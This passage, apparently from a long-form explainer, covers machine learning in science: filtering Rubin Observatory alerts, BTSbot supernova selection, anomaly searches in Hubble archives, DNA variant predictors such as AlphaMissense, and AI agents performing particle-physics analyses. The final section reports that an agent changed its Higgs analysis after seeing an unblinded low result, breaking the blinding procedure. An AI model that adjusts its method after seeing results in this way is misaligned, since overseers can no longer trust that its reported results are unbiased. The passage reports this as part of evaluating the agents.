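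The subtraction also leaves many spots that are not real. The two images may not line up exactly, a cosmic ray may have hit the camera, or the subtraction itself may have failed. Rubin Observatory (2026) warns in a draft of *Alert Production with the Vera C. Rubin Observatory* that such artefacts can outnumber real sources by ten to one. A neural network therefore gives each spot a reliability score.

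Even a very good network lets some artefacts through. If there are 1,000 real sources and 10,000 artefacts, and the network classifies 99% of each correctly, it passes 990 real sources and 100 artefacts, so about 9% of what it passes is artefacts.

The software next checks whether the object is already known. It searches for a known object within one arcsecond, roughly the width of a small coin four kilometres away, and then for any asteroid that should be there at that moment. Our supernova matches neither, so the software creates a new entry for it.

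Rubin sends out an alert within two minutes of taking the picture. The alert contains the new measurement, any earlier ones from the past 12 months, and small cut-outs of the new image, the template and the difference between them. Most cut-outs are only 30 pixels wide, but that is enough to show whether a spot looks like a star or a scratch.

Astronomers rarely read this stream directly. Seven brokers, software systems run by different research groups, receive all of it, and two more get their alerts through those seven. Few brokers can receive the full stream because the alerts are large and the data centre has limited bandwidth. LSST:UK (2026), the British partner in the project, reports that its broker Lasair easily took in millions of alerts when the stream began. Its developers had built the prototype for a stream less than a tenth of the size.

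The broker compares the supernova's position with catalogues of galaxies, stars and quasars, and estimates what kind of object it is. Astronomers write filters for what they want, such as anything new, getting brighter and close to a galaxy. If the supernova passes one of these filters, the astronomer who wrote it can request observations from another telescope. *Rubin Alert Leads to First Follow-Up Observations and Detection of Four Supernovae* (2026) describes the first complete trials of such a system, with telescopes around the world.

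If no filter picks out the supernova, astronomers can still find it later in Rubin's stored images, though by then it may have faded.

### Alert numbers in the survey's first months

Rubin issued its first public alerts on 24 February 2026, about 800,000 in one night. The night was atypical because, according to Rubin Observatory's *2026-02-27 Early Operations Update* (2026), the team spent that week photographing three fields hundreds of times to test the system. Unlike most of the sky, these fields also already had templates.

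The software cannot produce an alert without a template to subtract. In May, Blum's team was preparing to increase the number of alerts about tenfold by adding templates. For one of the six colour filters, the team planned to expand template coverage from 37 sections of sky to 436.

The ten-year survey began on the night of 29 June, according to Rubin Observatory's *2026-07-10 Early Operations Update* (2026). In the third week, the telescope took 2,669 exposures, but the software processed only 337 of them for alerts. Rubin Observatory's *LSST Update 2026-07-17* (2026) reports that about 1.4 million reliable detections were sent to brokers that week, or roughly 4,200 per processed exposure. If the software could process 1,000 exposures a night at that rate, it would send about four million alerts, more than half of the planned seven million.

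Then a storm forced the staff off the mountain. Snow still blocked the road in early August, according to a status notice from Rubin Observatory (2026). In November the telescope lost another 11 nights because a camera chiller broke. It reopened on 26 November. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) lists 23,301 good detections from 17 processed exposures, nearly all from that night.

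These figures are too patchy to show what to expect from a normal night, but they show that storms, repairs and missing templates can hold back a survey long before it produces more alerts than classifiers can handle.

### Ten objects among seven million alerts

When the stream does reach seven million alerts a night, rare objects will be hard to pick out even with excellent software. Suppose that ten of the alerts come from the kind of explosion an astronomer wants. A classifier finds all ten and wrongly passes only 0.1% of the rest. The number of false candidates is

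(7,000,000 − 10) × 0.001 ≈ 7,000

Only one candidate in about 700 is genuine, although the classifier is right 99.9% of the time. Rosenfeld's histograms had the same problem.

| Share of other alerts wrongly passed | False candidates per night | Genuine share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 7,000 | 0.14% |
| 0.01% | 700 | 1.4% |
| 0.0001% | 7 | 59% |

A person would need nearly 12 hours to look at 7,000 candidates at the speed Schawinski reached with Sloan galaxies, one every six seconds. A telescope that took spectra of 30 candidates a night would need almost eight months to get through one night's list.

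A stricter classifier might find seven of the ten but let through only 70 false candidates, so one in 11 of the candidates it accepted would be genuine. Like Galaxy Zoo's strictest voting rule, it would suit an astronomer who wants a few clear examples but not one who wants a count.

The calculation also leaves out catalogues of known objects, which real searches can use to remove a large share of unwanted alerts. Most alerts come from variable stars, asteroids and active galaxies, and a variable star can set off a new alert each time Rubin photographs it. If catalogues removed 99% of the unwanted alerts and the classifier still made errors on 0.1% of the rest, there would be only about 70 false candidates.

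The second condition is the difficult one. The classifier will probably make more mistakes on the alerts that survive the catalogue check, because they are likely to be more confusing. A second classifier trained on the same examples would probably share those mistakes, so a new observation is a better check. But an astronomer who waits three nights for one may miss the early light that made the object worth finding.

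### Telescope time for spectra

The Zwicky Transient Facility, a camera on a telescope at Palomar in California, has been producing public alerts since 2018. For its Bright Transient Survey, astronomers try to get a spectrum of every supernova and similar explosion above a certain brightness. Perley and colleagues (2020), in the second paper on the survey, measured how often they succeeded:

| Peak brightness | Share with a spectrum |
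|---|---|
| Brighter than magnitude 18 | 97% |
| Brighter than magnitude 18.5 | 93% |
| Brighter than magnitude 19 | 75% |

The share falls quickly because fainter objects are both more numerous and slower to observe.

Until recently, people chose the targets for the Bright Transient Survey by looking through candidates every day. Northwestern University estimates that they spent 2,200 hours on this over six years. BTSbot, a neural network developed there, now does the same job. It takes the three cut-out images from an alert and 25 other pieces of information, such as how long ago the object appeared, and scores how likely the object is to be a bright transient.

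*The Zwicky Transient Facility Bright Transient Survey III* (Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that BTSbot found every bright transient in its test data, on average about an hour sooner than people did. In live use between December 2023 and May 2024, it selected 609 objects, 96% of which were real transients outside our galaxy.

In October 2023, BTSbot picked out a new object, now called SN 2023tyk, and requested a spectrum from a robotic telescope at Palomar. Another program, SNIascore, identified the object as a Type Ia supernova from its spectrum, and the system announced the result to astronomers, all without human involvement. SNIascore recognises only this common type, so other explosions needed a different program or a person to classify them.

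BTSbot saved a great deal of human attention but could not add many spectra. The survey was already getting spectra for 93% of its main targets, and each one still takes as much telescope time as before.

Most of Rubin's discoveries are too faint for this system. Rubin's single exposures detect objects down to about magnitude 24, and an object that faint appears around 160 times dimmer than one at magnitude 18.5. Taking its spectrum requires a much larger telescope and often a long exposure.

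Astronomers expect to get spectra for only a few percent of Rubin's transients. The largest planned effort is TiDES, a five-year programme on 4MOST, an instrument in Chile that can observe many objects at once. Frohmaier and colleagues describe the programme in *TiDES* (2025) and plan to take spectra of more than 30,000 transients while they are still shining. Astronomers usually forecast that Rubin will find three to four million supernovae in ten years, so TiDES would cover roughly 2% of those found during its five years.

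Other kinds of follow-up are scarce too. NRAO's *Rubin Observatory Alerts* explains how the Very Large Array, a group of radio dishes in New Mexico, will check Rubin discoveries for radio waves. Staff review requests once a day and put approved ones in a queue for up to 48 hours, to fill gaps between other observations. Each target gets at most two minutes of observation, and some are never observed.

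### Classification from brightness alone

If most supernovae will never have a spectrum, astronomers have to learn what they can from how a supernova's brightness changes in each colour. This works very well for some purposes.

Type Ia supernovae all reach nearly the same true brightness once astronomers correct for how quickly they fade, so their apparent brightness gives their distance. The Dark Energy Survey used 1,635 of them to study how the expansion of the universe has changed (DES Collaboration, 2024, *Cosmology Results with ~1500 New High-redshift Type Ia Supernovae*). The survey had spectra for only a minority of the explosions themselves and used machine learning to identify the rest.

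Some of the 1,635 supernovae are bound to be types other than Ia. *Cosmological biases from supernova photometric classification* (Vincenzi et al., 2023) used simulations to estimate that between 0.8% and 3.5% of the sample would be misclassified. This would shift the main measure of dark energy, which is about −1, by less than 0.008. The error is small because the analysis weights each supernova by the probability that it is a Type Ia.

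The survey still needed spectra of the galaxies in which the stars exploded, because the stretching of a galaxy's light, its redshift, shows how much the universe has expanded since the light set out. A galaxy does not fade as an exploded star does, so astronomers could take its spectrum years later, and they could observe hundreds of galaxies at a time. TiDES plans to do the same for more than 200,000 galaxies.

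Brightness is a less reliable guide to the rarer types of supernova. *SuperRAENN* (Villar and colleagues, 2020) sorted supernovae into five types with an overall accuracy of 87%, but the share of each type's labels that were correct, averaged equally across the five types, was only 66%. The overall figure is higher because Type Ia supernovae are common and fairly easy to recognise. A sample of a rare type chosen this way would include many supernovae of other types.

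More labelled examples would help, but reliable labels come from spectra, which are available mainly for bright, nearby objects. In a 2018 competition based on simulated Rubin data, entrants used 7,848 labelled objects to classify about 3.5 million others, most of them fainter. Kyle Boone won partly by making the bright examples look more distant, dimming them and removing some of the observations. In *Avocado* (2019), he describes how this made the training data more like the objects his program had to classify, though the method cannot supply examples of a type that nobody has identified.

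A record of brightness also leaves out much of the physics. In 2021 the Zwicky Transient Facility found SN 2021yfj, a bright, blue supernova that only its spectrum set apart from others. The spectrum contained strong lines of silicon, sulphur and argon, and Schulze and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Nature* that the star had lost its outer layers almost down to the core before it exploded. Astronomers had expected layers containing these elements deep inside massive stars but had never seen them exposed like this.

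### Oddities in the archives

An object that nobody has described has no labeled examples for software to learn from. Anomaly detection is one way to look for such objects, and the CMS trigger also uses it. With archived data, unlike in the trigger, a person has time to inspect the results and correct the software.

In *Astronomaly at scale* (2024), Etsebeth and colleagues searched almost four million galaxies for unusual ones. A neural network first reduced each image to a list of numbers. A method called an isolation forest then repeatedly split the galaxies into groups, each time at a random value of one of those numbers. Galaxies with unusual values end up alone after only a few splits, much sooner than ordinary ones.

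On its own, this method put too many camera artefacts near the top of the list, because they really are unusual. So the researchers rated some of the images by how interesting they were, and the program used the ratings to rearrange the rest. Of the 2,000 images then at the top, 1,635 showed something they counted as an anomaly. Nearly all were familiar kinds of object:

| Kind of object | Number |
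|---|---|
| Likely galaxy mergers | 1,609 |
| Possible gravitational lenses | 8 |
| Unidentified, with very unusual shapes | 18 |

*Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts from the Hubble legacy archive* (2025) describes a larger search, which David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez at the European Space Agency ran with a program called AnomalyMatch. The program learned from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones while the researchers corrected it. It then searched the whole collection of Hubble cut-outs in two or three days.

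O'Ryan and Gómez themselves looked at the highest-scoring images and confirmed more than 1,300 anomalies, about one in every 75,000 cut-outs. More than 800 of these had never appeared in the scientific literature. They included 417 merging or interacting galaxies, 86 possible gravitational lenses and 18 "jellyfish" galaxies, which trail streams of gas.

The researchers could place almost all of the anomalies in a known class by eye, and only a few dozen fitted none. This is partly because the program learned from people's choices, so it favoured the kinds of oddity they already found interesting. But sorting an object into a class does not explain it, or even prove that the class is right. To confirm one of the 86 lenses, astronomers would normally need a spectrum showing that the arc is farther away than the galaxy in front of it. The program took three days to search pictures that had been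 in Hubble's archive for up to three decades, but the best candidates then had to wait for telescope time.

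## Predicting the effects of DNA variants, 2015 to 2026

Geneticists have far more variants with unconfirmed effects than astronomers have possible lenses from Hubble. Laboratories that find a variant in a patient can submit it to ClinVar, a free public database run by the US National Institutes of Health, and classify it as pathogenic (able to cause disease), likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. Most variants in ClinVar are of uncertain significance. Doctors can't use these results to diagnose or treat anyone, and patients often find them distressing.

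### A growing backlog of uncertain variants

The ClinVar database held more than 568,000 different variants at the end of 2019, according to NCBI's *ClinVar Celebrates 1 Million Submissions* (2019). Landrum, Chitipiralla and colleagues report in *ClinVar* that about five years later it held over three million, from more than 2,800 organisations. Variants of uncertain clinical significance have been the largest group every year since 2015, and dbaldridge-lab's *ClinVar Variant Clinical Significance Classifications for SNVs and small indels (2015-Present)* shows that they are also the fastest-growing.

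*ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* followed 24 cancer genes from March 2022 to March 2024. The number of variants with a well-supported verdict rose by about 10,600, and the number of uncertain ones by 34,600. The uncertain share fell only slightly, from 77.4% to 77.1%, because geneticists were resolving variants faster than before but tests were also finding new ones faster.

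The problem is worst for missense variants, in which one changed DNA letter swaps one amino acid in a protein for another. An average person has more than 9,000 of these, nearly all harmless. About 90% of the missense variants in ClinVar are classified as uncertain. People of non-European ancestry get uncertain results more often, because researchers have studied fewer people like them.

### From evidence to a verdict

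Most laboratories follow rules published in 2015 by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. The rules list 28 criteria for classifying variants. For example, a variant that is common in healthy people is probably benign, while one that affected relatives share is more suspicious. Laboratory experiments and computer predictions also count as evidence.

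In 2018 Sean Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the rules roughly follow the laws of probability, and geneticists have since turned them into a points system. Weak ("supporting") evidence is worth one point, moderate evidence two, strong evidence four and very strong evidence eight. Evidence that a variant is harmless gets negative points. Each point multiplies the odds that the variant causes disease by about 2.08:

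odds = (1/9) × 2.08^points

The 1/9 is the starting assumption that one in ten of the variants under review is harmful. A draft of the next version of the rules, which Laner (2026), in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, summarises, has these classes:

| Total points | Probability that the variant causes disease | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Over 99% | Pathogenic |
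| 6 to 9 | 90% to 99% | Likely pathogenic |
| 0 to 5 | 10% to 81% | Uncertain significance |
| −1 to −3 | 1% to 5% | Likely benign |
| −4 or less | Under 1% | Benign |

A variant needs six points to be called likely pathogenic but only one negative point to be called likely benign. This makes sense if most variants are harmless, but some experts dislike it. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, laboratories applied the draft standards to 30 variants. They mostly reached the same verdicts, but for two of the variants that became likely benign on a single point, 42% of the reviewers disagreed with their own verdict.

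Under the 2015 rules, a prediction could add only one point, and only if every program the laboratory consulted agreed. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues estimated how many points predictions should add in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (2022). They collected 11,834 variants already classified as pathogenic or benign, leaving out those they knew the programs had trained on. For each score a program could give, they estimated how many variants with similar scores were pathogenic. The most extreme scores from several of the 13 programs justified four points.

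In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) extended this calibration to newer programs, including Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, which also reached four points. But Pejaver notes in *Expanding and automating the calibration of computational tools for clinical variant classification* that the newer programs sometimes reached four points for few variants, and were at best modestly better than the older ones.

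A likely pathogenic classification requires six points, so a prediction worth four needs support from other evidence. The draft rules may relax this requirement. In the pilot, one missense variant scored eight points on predictive data alone, and all 25 reviewers who classified it called it likely pathogenic. The draft is not final, and ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) lists a July 2026 change to how the pilot software calculates some of the points.

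### AlphaMissense and changes in proteins

AlphaMissense is adapted from AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaMissense scores a variant using the sequences of related proteins and the structure around the changed amino acid. If an amino acid is the same in fish, mice and people, for instance, changing it is more likely to do harm.

Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023) explains that the developers trained AlphaMissense without doctors' verdicts. They labelled variants that are common in humans and closely related primates as benign, and variants that nobody had seen as pathogenic. Many of the pathogenic labels must be wrong, since plenty of harmless variants are just rare. But harmful variants make up a larger share of the unseen variants than of the common ones, so the model can still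 learn from the labels. Because AlphaMissense didn't learn from doctors' verdicts, ClinVar is a fairer test for it than for programs that trained on ClinVar.

AlphaMissense gives each variant a score between 0 and 1. DeepMind chose cut-offs that gave 90% precision on known disease variants, and used them to sort all 71 million possible missense variants, of which human experts had classified about 0.1%. The results were 57% likely benign, 32% likely pathogenic and 11% uncertain.

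The chance that a high-scoring variant is pathogenic depends on how common pathogenic variants are among those tested, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of disease. Suppose a cut-off catches 90% of pathogenic variants and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones. If half the variants tested are pathogenic, 90% of the flagged variants will be pathogenic. Pejaver and colleagues estimated that only 4.41% of the rare missense variants in a large population survey were pathogenic. With that mix, only 29% of the flagged variants would be pathogenic. This is the same difficulty as finding ten rare explosions among seven million alerts, and it is one reason the clinical cut-offs are stricter than DeepMind's. For example, *A comprehensive framework for the interpretation of TTN missense variants* gives three negative points only for scores of 0.070 or below.

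### How well the predictions hold up

In DeepMind's test on ClinVar, AlphaMissense ranked a random pathogenic variant above a random benign one more than nine times in ten (an area under the curve above 0.9). It also predicted laboratory measurements on 25 proteins better than other programs did, but the correlation was only about 0.5, where 1 would mean it ranked the variants in exactly the same order as the experiments. Ranking variants within one protein is probably harder than telling harmful from harmless ones across thousands of genes, because some genes tolerate changes much better than others.

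AlphaMissense can be much less accurate for particular genes than it is on average. *Making sense of missense* reports that it classified as pathogenic 15 of 18 variants in the gene *IRF6* that experiments had shown to be benign. *Assessing the Utility of ColabFold and AlphaMissense in Determining Missense Variant Pathogenicity* reports that it correctly classified 31 of 42 pathogenic variants in a family of genes for muscle receptors, but only eight of 19 benign ones. These samples are small, but the results are relevant to doctors interpreting variants in these genes.

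A different problem arises with the gene *CPA1*. Some of its variants cause pancreatitis by giving the protein a harmful new property, while variants that only stop the protein from working are typically benign. AlphaMissense often classified these loss-of-function variants as pathogenic. Its scores may have correctly reflected damage to the protein, but that damage does not cause pancreatitis.

*Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification for variants* compared the model's predictions with classifications made under the clinical rules for 5,845 variants. The two matched for 86% of the pathogenic variants and 72% of the benign ones. AlphaMissense classified all but about 400 of the 4,085 uncertain variants, but it makes too many mistakes for doctors to base surgery on its predictions alone.

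Training on laboratory measurements instead of population data seems to make predictions more accurate. Geno'X's *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* (2026), a summary of a paper by Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues, describes FuncVEP, a family of programs trained on such measurements. In a comparison with 48 existing predictors, FuncVEP raised accuracy from 78.8% to 84.6% on laboratory tests and from 90.1% to 92.4% on clinical ones.

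The laboratory data varied in quality. Kayaalp and colleagues tested whether each set of measurements could separate known pathogenic variants from benign ones. They divided the usual threshold for statistical significance by 274 to correct for the number of tests (the trials factor). Only 26 studies, covering 11 genes, passed.

### AlphaGenome and Evo 2

AlphaMissense cannot score variants in the roughly 98% of the genome that does not code for proteins, including those in RNU4-2. Some of this DNA controls when cells switch genes on and how they edit the RNA copied from them.

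DeepMind's AlphaGenome, first released in June 2025, takes up to a million DNA letters as input. DeepMind trained it on measurements from human and mouse cells, such as how active each gene is and where cells cut and rejoin RNA. It predicts thousands of these measurements for any sequence. To score a variant, a researcher runs the model with and without the changed letter and compares the two sets of predictions. A large difference suggests that the variant changes how cells use a gene, but doesn't show whether this makes anybody ill.

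Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in 2025, did not need laboratory measurements. They trained it to predict the next letter in DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and many other organisms. It can then score a variant by how much less likely the sequence becomes:

score = log P(sequence with the variant) − log P(reference sequence)

A strongly negative score means the changed sequence looks unlike the sequences evolution tends to keep. The score works for both coding and non-coding DNA, but unlike AlphaGenome's output, it does not show what goes wrong in the cell.

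Each of the three billion letters in the genome can change to any of three others, so there are about nine billion possible one-letter variants. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*, reports the September release of the AlphaGenome Atlas, which predicts the effects of all of them. Liu (2026), in *一口气算完90亿种DNA变化，谷歌用AI破解罕见病*, puts its size at a petabyte. The atlas includes a new score that combines AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense, so researchers can rank coding and non-coding variants together.

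Laura Covill at the Broad Institute used this score to rank the millions of variants in a rare-disease search, and found an important error in how cells edit the message from the gene *DNM1*. Gareth Hawkes at the University of Exeter used data on more than 54,000 people to look for rare non-coding variants that affect protein levels in the blood. In one region, the Atlas cut the candidates from 526 to four, which saves a great deal of work if the real cause is among the four. Both examples come from early users whom DeepMind chose to feature, so they show the Atlas at its best, not how often it succeeds.

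### Testing thousands of variants at once

To test a variant, scientists used to make it, put it in cells and measure the effect, which could take months. They can now test nearly every possible variant in a gene in one experiment, called a multiplexed assay. Tejura, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two types of multiplexed assay in *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance*.

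The first, saturation genome editing, works for genes that certain laboratory-grown human cells need to survive. Researchers edit a different one-letter change into each cell, using cells with only one copy of the gene so that a healthy copy can't hide the damage. They then let the cells grow. Cells with a harmful variant die or multiply slowly. By sequencing the DNA of the whole population at the start and the end, the researchers can count how common each variant was. A simple score is

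score = log₂(share at the end / share at the start)

If a variant falls from one cell in 2,000 to one in 32,000, its score is log₂(1/16), or −4. A harmless variant scores near 0.

The second assay, VAMP-seq, measures how much of a protein a cell contains. Researchers attach a fluorescent protein to each version of the protein being studied, so cells that contain less of that protein glow less. A machine sorts the cells by brightness, and sequencing shows which variants were in the dim groups. This works well because many harmful missense variants make a protein unstable, so the cell breaks it down. But the assay misses variants that stop the protein from working without changing its amount.

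In both assays, the sequencing machine does the counting, so cheaper sequencing has made this kind of interpretation cheaper too. Tejura and colleagues measured 62,215 variants in ten genes. For the genes they edited directly, 93% to 97% of the variants the assay marked as damaging were known to be pathogenic, and the assay identified 94% to 97% of the pathogenic ones. These results are much better than AlphaMissense's in the difficult genes above.

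Coverage is limited. Atlas of Variant Effects' *We're pleased to share our 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than seven million measurements in over 700 genes, but some of these genes are from other organisms. Tejura and colleagues could assemble suitable data for only 40 human genes, about 1% of those that matter in the clinic. Costs are hard to determine. NIH's *The Center for Actionable Variant Analysis; measuring variant function at scale* (2022) lists an award of $1,986,477 to a University of Washington centre for such work, but not a price per gene.

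Each gene also needs an assay that can detect the right kind of damage. Tejura and colleagues tested variants of 30 genes in three smaller assays, which measured how much protein was present, where it was in the cell and how well it bound to other proteins. For a third of the genes, none of the three assays detected anything wrong with the pathogenic variants.

Even a good assay or predictor needs variants with known effects to show what its scores mean. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) report in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* that only about 3% of disease genes have enough known variants to calibrate predictions for that gene alone. In *MSH2*, a cancer gene, calibrating this way raised the share of known variants with evidence in the right direction from 53% to 93%. For the other genes, they pooled parts of proteins that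 the predictors score similarly, which produced smaller gains.

### One variant from uncertain to likely pathogenic

In an invented case, a child has signs of tuberous sclerosis, a disease that causes benign tumours, and a missense variant in *TSC2*, one of the genes responsible. One faulty copy of the gene is enough to cause the disease. The scores are also invented, but they follow the points system.

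| Evidence | Points | Total | Probability of causing disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in large population surveys has the variant | 1 | 1 | 19% |
| A predictor gives it a high score | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| In VAMP-seq, cells contain much less of the protein | 2 | 5 | 81% |
| Three affected relatives also have it | 2 | 7 | 95% |

The family evidence is worth two points. The child's mother, brother and aunt all have the disease. If the variant caused it, they should all carry the variant. If the variant had nothing to do with the disease, each would still have a 50% chance of carrying it, so all three would carry it only one time in eight. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds that the variant is the cause by eight. Two points require a factor of 4.3, and three require 9.

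Without the evidence from the relatives, the variant would have stayed at five points and remained uncertain, and faster software would not have changed that. If the assay had given strong evidence that the protein was normal, worth −4 points, the total after three steps would have been −1, which is in the likely benign range.

Adding up points is valid only if each piece of evidence is independent. A predictor trained on assay results, such as FuncVEP, could violate this assumption. If its training data had included the *TSC2* results, counting both its score and the assay would partly count the same experiment twice. The draft rules are partly meant to prevent such double counting.

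Laner also warns that classifying a variant is not the same as diagnosing a patient. *TSC2* variants can cause tuberous sclerosis, but if the child's main problem were a heart defect with another cause, classifying the variant correctly would not explain the defect.

### Clearing the backlog in 40 genes

Tejura and colleagues used assays and predictions, without family or clinical evidence, to assess 16,115 uncertain variants in their 40 genes. They could classify 75% of them, 11,184 as benign or likely benign and 951 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. None of the 951 was classified on predictions alone, since all had assay evidence, and 18% had only assay evidence.

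The team tested the method on 10,228 variants with known classifications. Its results matched for 69% and were inconclusive for 30%. It reversed only 67 classifications, but 62 of those were pathogenic variants that it labeled benign, which is the more dangerous mistake. Some of the new benign classifications rest on a single negative point, and the team estimates that relying on evidence this weak would miss about 40% of pathogenic variants.

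The remaining 3,980 variants stayed uncertain for several reasons:

| Why the variant stayed uncertain | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No usable assay result, prediction or both | 2,154 | 54% |
| Assay and prediction disagreed | About 1,300 | 33% |
| Both agreed, but too weakly | 531 | 13% |

More computing could supply some missing predictions, but 1,688 of the variants had no usable assay result. Another 698 were one or two points short of likely pathogenic, and testing a few relatives might supply the missing points for some of them.

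### What patients have gained

Reclassifying a variant helps patients who have already been tested only if someone reviews their records again. *The new frontier of newborn screening* describes a study of newborns with suspected genetic disease in which reclassification led to 19 more diagnoses, raising the diagnosis rate from 30.2% to 33.0%. The review adds that half of reclassifications came at least seven months after the first test. *Imprecision medicine* (2025), which examined the records of 5,158 patients, found gaps in how reclassifications are reported. According to *Reclassification of VUS in BRCA1 and BRCA2*, slow manual curation leaves variants listed as uncertain in ClinVar when the evidence to call them benign already exists.

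Larger programmes have made bigger gains, though not only from better software. The British project that diagnosed 27% of its first 1,133 children had diagnosed about 41% of 13,449 by 2023. In that time, researchers linked many more genes to developmental disorders, partly by comparing the project's patients.

Solve-RD, a European project, gives the best breakdown of why old cases become solvable. Its researchers went back to the data of 6,004 families without a diagnosis, and in 2025 they reported that a systematic reanalysis had solved 506 of them, or 8.4%. Separate expert reviews solved another 249. The systematic reanalysis identified 552 disease-causing variants:

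| What had changed since the first analysis | Variants |
|---|---|
| Experts in the project reassessed the variant | 210 |
| ClinVar had a new verdict on it | 187 |
| Specialised software found a type of variant that the first analysis had missed | 88 |
| Researchers had newly linked the gene to disease | 67 |

With the right software alone, the first laboratory could have found the 88 variants in the third row in the same data. Finding the 254 in the second and fourth rows depended largely on what others had learned in the meantime, often from other patients or from experiments. The experts' 210 were probably a mixture of both kinds.

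About 87% of the families still had no diagnosis. Most had data only from the protein-coding part of the genome, so for some the cause may lie in their unsequenced DNA, and AlphaGenome cannot score a variant that sequencing has not found. Others may have a suspicious variant in a gene that no one has yet linked to their disease. A better predictor can rank such a variant higher, but geneticists usually need other patients to prove the link, as with RNU4-2. For the rarest disorders, there may be only a handful of such patients in the world, many of whom have never had their genomes sequenced.

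Assay data should become less scarce. Lea Starita, one of the leaders of the 40-gene study, told the Brotman Baty Institute's *Incredible Collaboration* that the aim is to cover at least 1,000 clinically important genes within five to ten years. In 2020 the US National Human Genome Research Institute predicted that the term "variant of uncertain significance" would be obsolete by 2030. Starita's colleague Doug Fowler expects that using their method on every clinically relevant gene would make uncertain variants far less of a problem but would not make the term obsolete.

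## AI agents that carry out whole analyses, 2025 and 2026

AlphaMissense scores variants from 0 to 1, and BTSbot scores alerts. With both tools, people still chose the question, prepared the data and decided what to do with the answer. Since about 2025, scientists have been handing those jobs to AI agents too.

Scientists give whole analyses to AI agents. An agent is a large language model, a program trained to continue text, that can operate a computer. It writes code, runs it, reads the output or error message, and decides what to try next. *Agentic genomics* describes a researcher asking for an analysis in plain language. The agent then picks the tools, downloads reference data, sets the parameters and returns results. Agents can also read papers, estimate uncertainties and draft the write-up. An agent's accuracy is much harder to measure than a classifier's, because a classifier makes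 one kind of decision millions of times, while an agent makes many different decisions once each.

### Just Furnish Context

The most ambitious test so far is in particle physics. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) ran a system called Just Furnish Context (JFC) on public data from the CMS, ALEPH and DELPHI detectors. ALEPH and DELPHI were part of the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), which occupied the LHC's tunnel until 2000.

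For each analysis, the agents received a short prompt that named the measurement and the location of the data. They also had written instructions on how a large collaboration carries out an analysis, which conventions the field follows and how agents should pass work to each other. For the ALEPH analyses they could search a library of LEP papers. They had no template code to fill in. The work then went through these steps:

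1. Read two or three similar published analyses, choose which events to use and list the likely sources of error.
2. Explore the data files.
3. Select the events and estimate the background, meaning ordinary events that resemble the wanted ones.
4. Build the statistical model and test it on simulated data.
5. Run everything on a random 10% of the real data.
6. Stop until a physicist approves, asks for changes or ends the analysis.
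7. Run on all the data and write the final report.

Steps 4 to 6 copy a practice called blinding. Physicists settle their method before they look at the answer, so that they can't adjust the method, even unconsciously, to make the answer look right.

Other agents reviewed the work at each stage. One played a senior physicist and judged the physics without seeing the instructions. Another checked for impossible results, such as a negative number of events, and the agent that settled disputes could not overrule it. But the reviewers ran on the same model as the agent doing the analysis, Claude Opus 4.8, so they could make the same mistakes, much as Galaxy Zoo's volunteers all mistook distant spirals for ellipticals.

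Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the agents' numbers with published values, using

pull = (agent's value − published value) / √(agent's uncertainty² + published uncertainty²)

A pull between −2 and 2 counts as reasonable agreement, and eight of the nine fell in that range. Six of the nine are:

| Quantity | Published | Agent | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 |
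| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 |
| Share of the Z's decays to quarks that produce bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 |
| Higgs decays to tau particles, relative to theory | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 |

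This agreement is less impressive because a large uncertainty makes it easier to agree with a published result. In seven of the nine comparisons, the agent's uncertainty was about five to 22 times the published one, partly because the public data often cover only part of what an experiment recorded and lack some calibrations. The agents could also read the papers whose results they were reproducing.

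The agent got the width of the Z boson wrong, although this was one of the two quantities for which its uncertainty was only about three times the published one. LEP physicists measured the width by changing the beam energy in small steps and counting collisions at each step. The counts form a peak, and its width shows how quickly the Z decays. The agent's selection kept a different share of the collisions at energies away from the peak, and the agent corrected for this imperfectly, so its peak was too narrow.

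One ALEPH result had no published value to compare it with. The agents measured the Lund jet plane, a map of the angles and momenta at which a jet's particles split off. Moreno and colleagues believe nobody had measured it in electron–positron collisions before, and they call the result a candidate for others to check. DELPHI's data would allow an independent check. The team ran that analysis with an earlier model but does not present the numbers.

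### The errors in the JFC analyses

Moreno's team looked closely at two of the analyses, the Higgs measurement and the Lund jet plane. In the Higgs measurement, the agent's initial fit to the full data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent had assumed an arbitrary 35% uncertainty in the number of background events containing top quarks, although it had already measured that number from the data. It then noticed this and used its own measurement, which changed the result to 1.20 ± 1.13. The correction was probably right, but the agent made it after seeing a low result, which blinding is supposed to prevent, and the new result was closer to what theory predicts.

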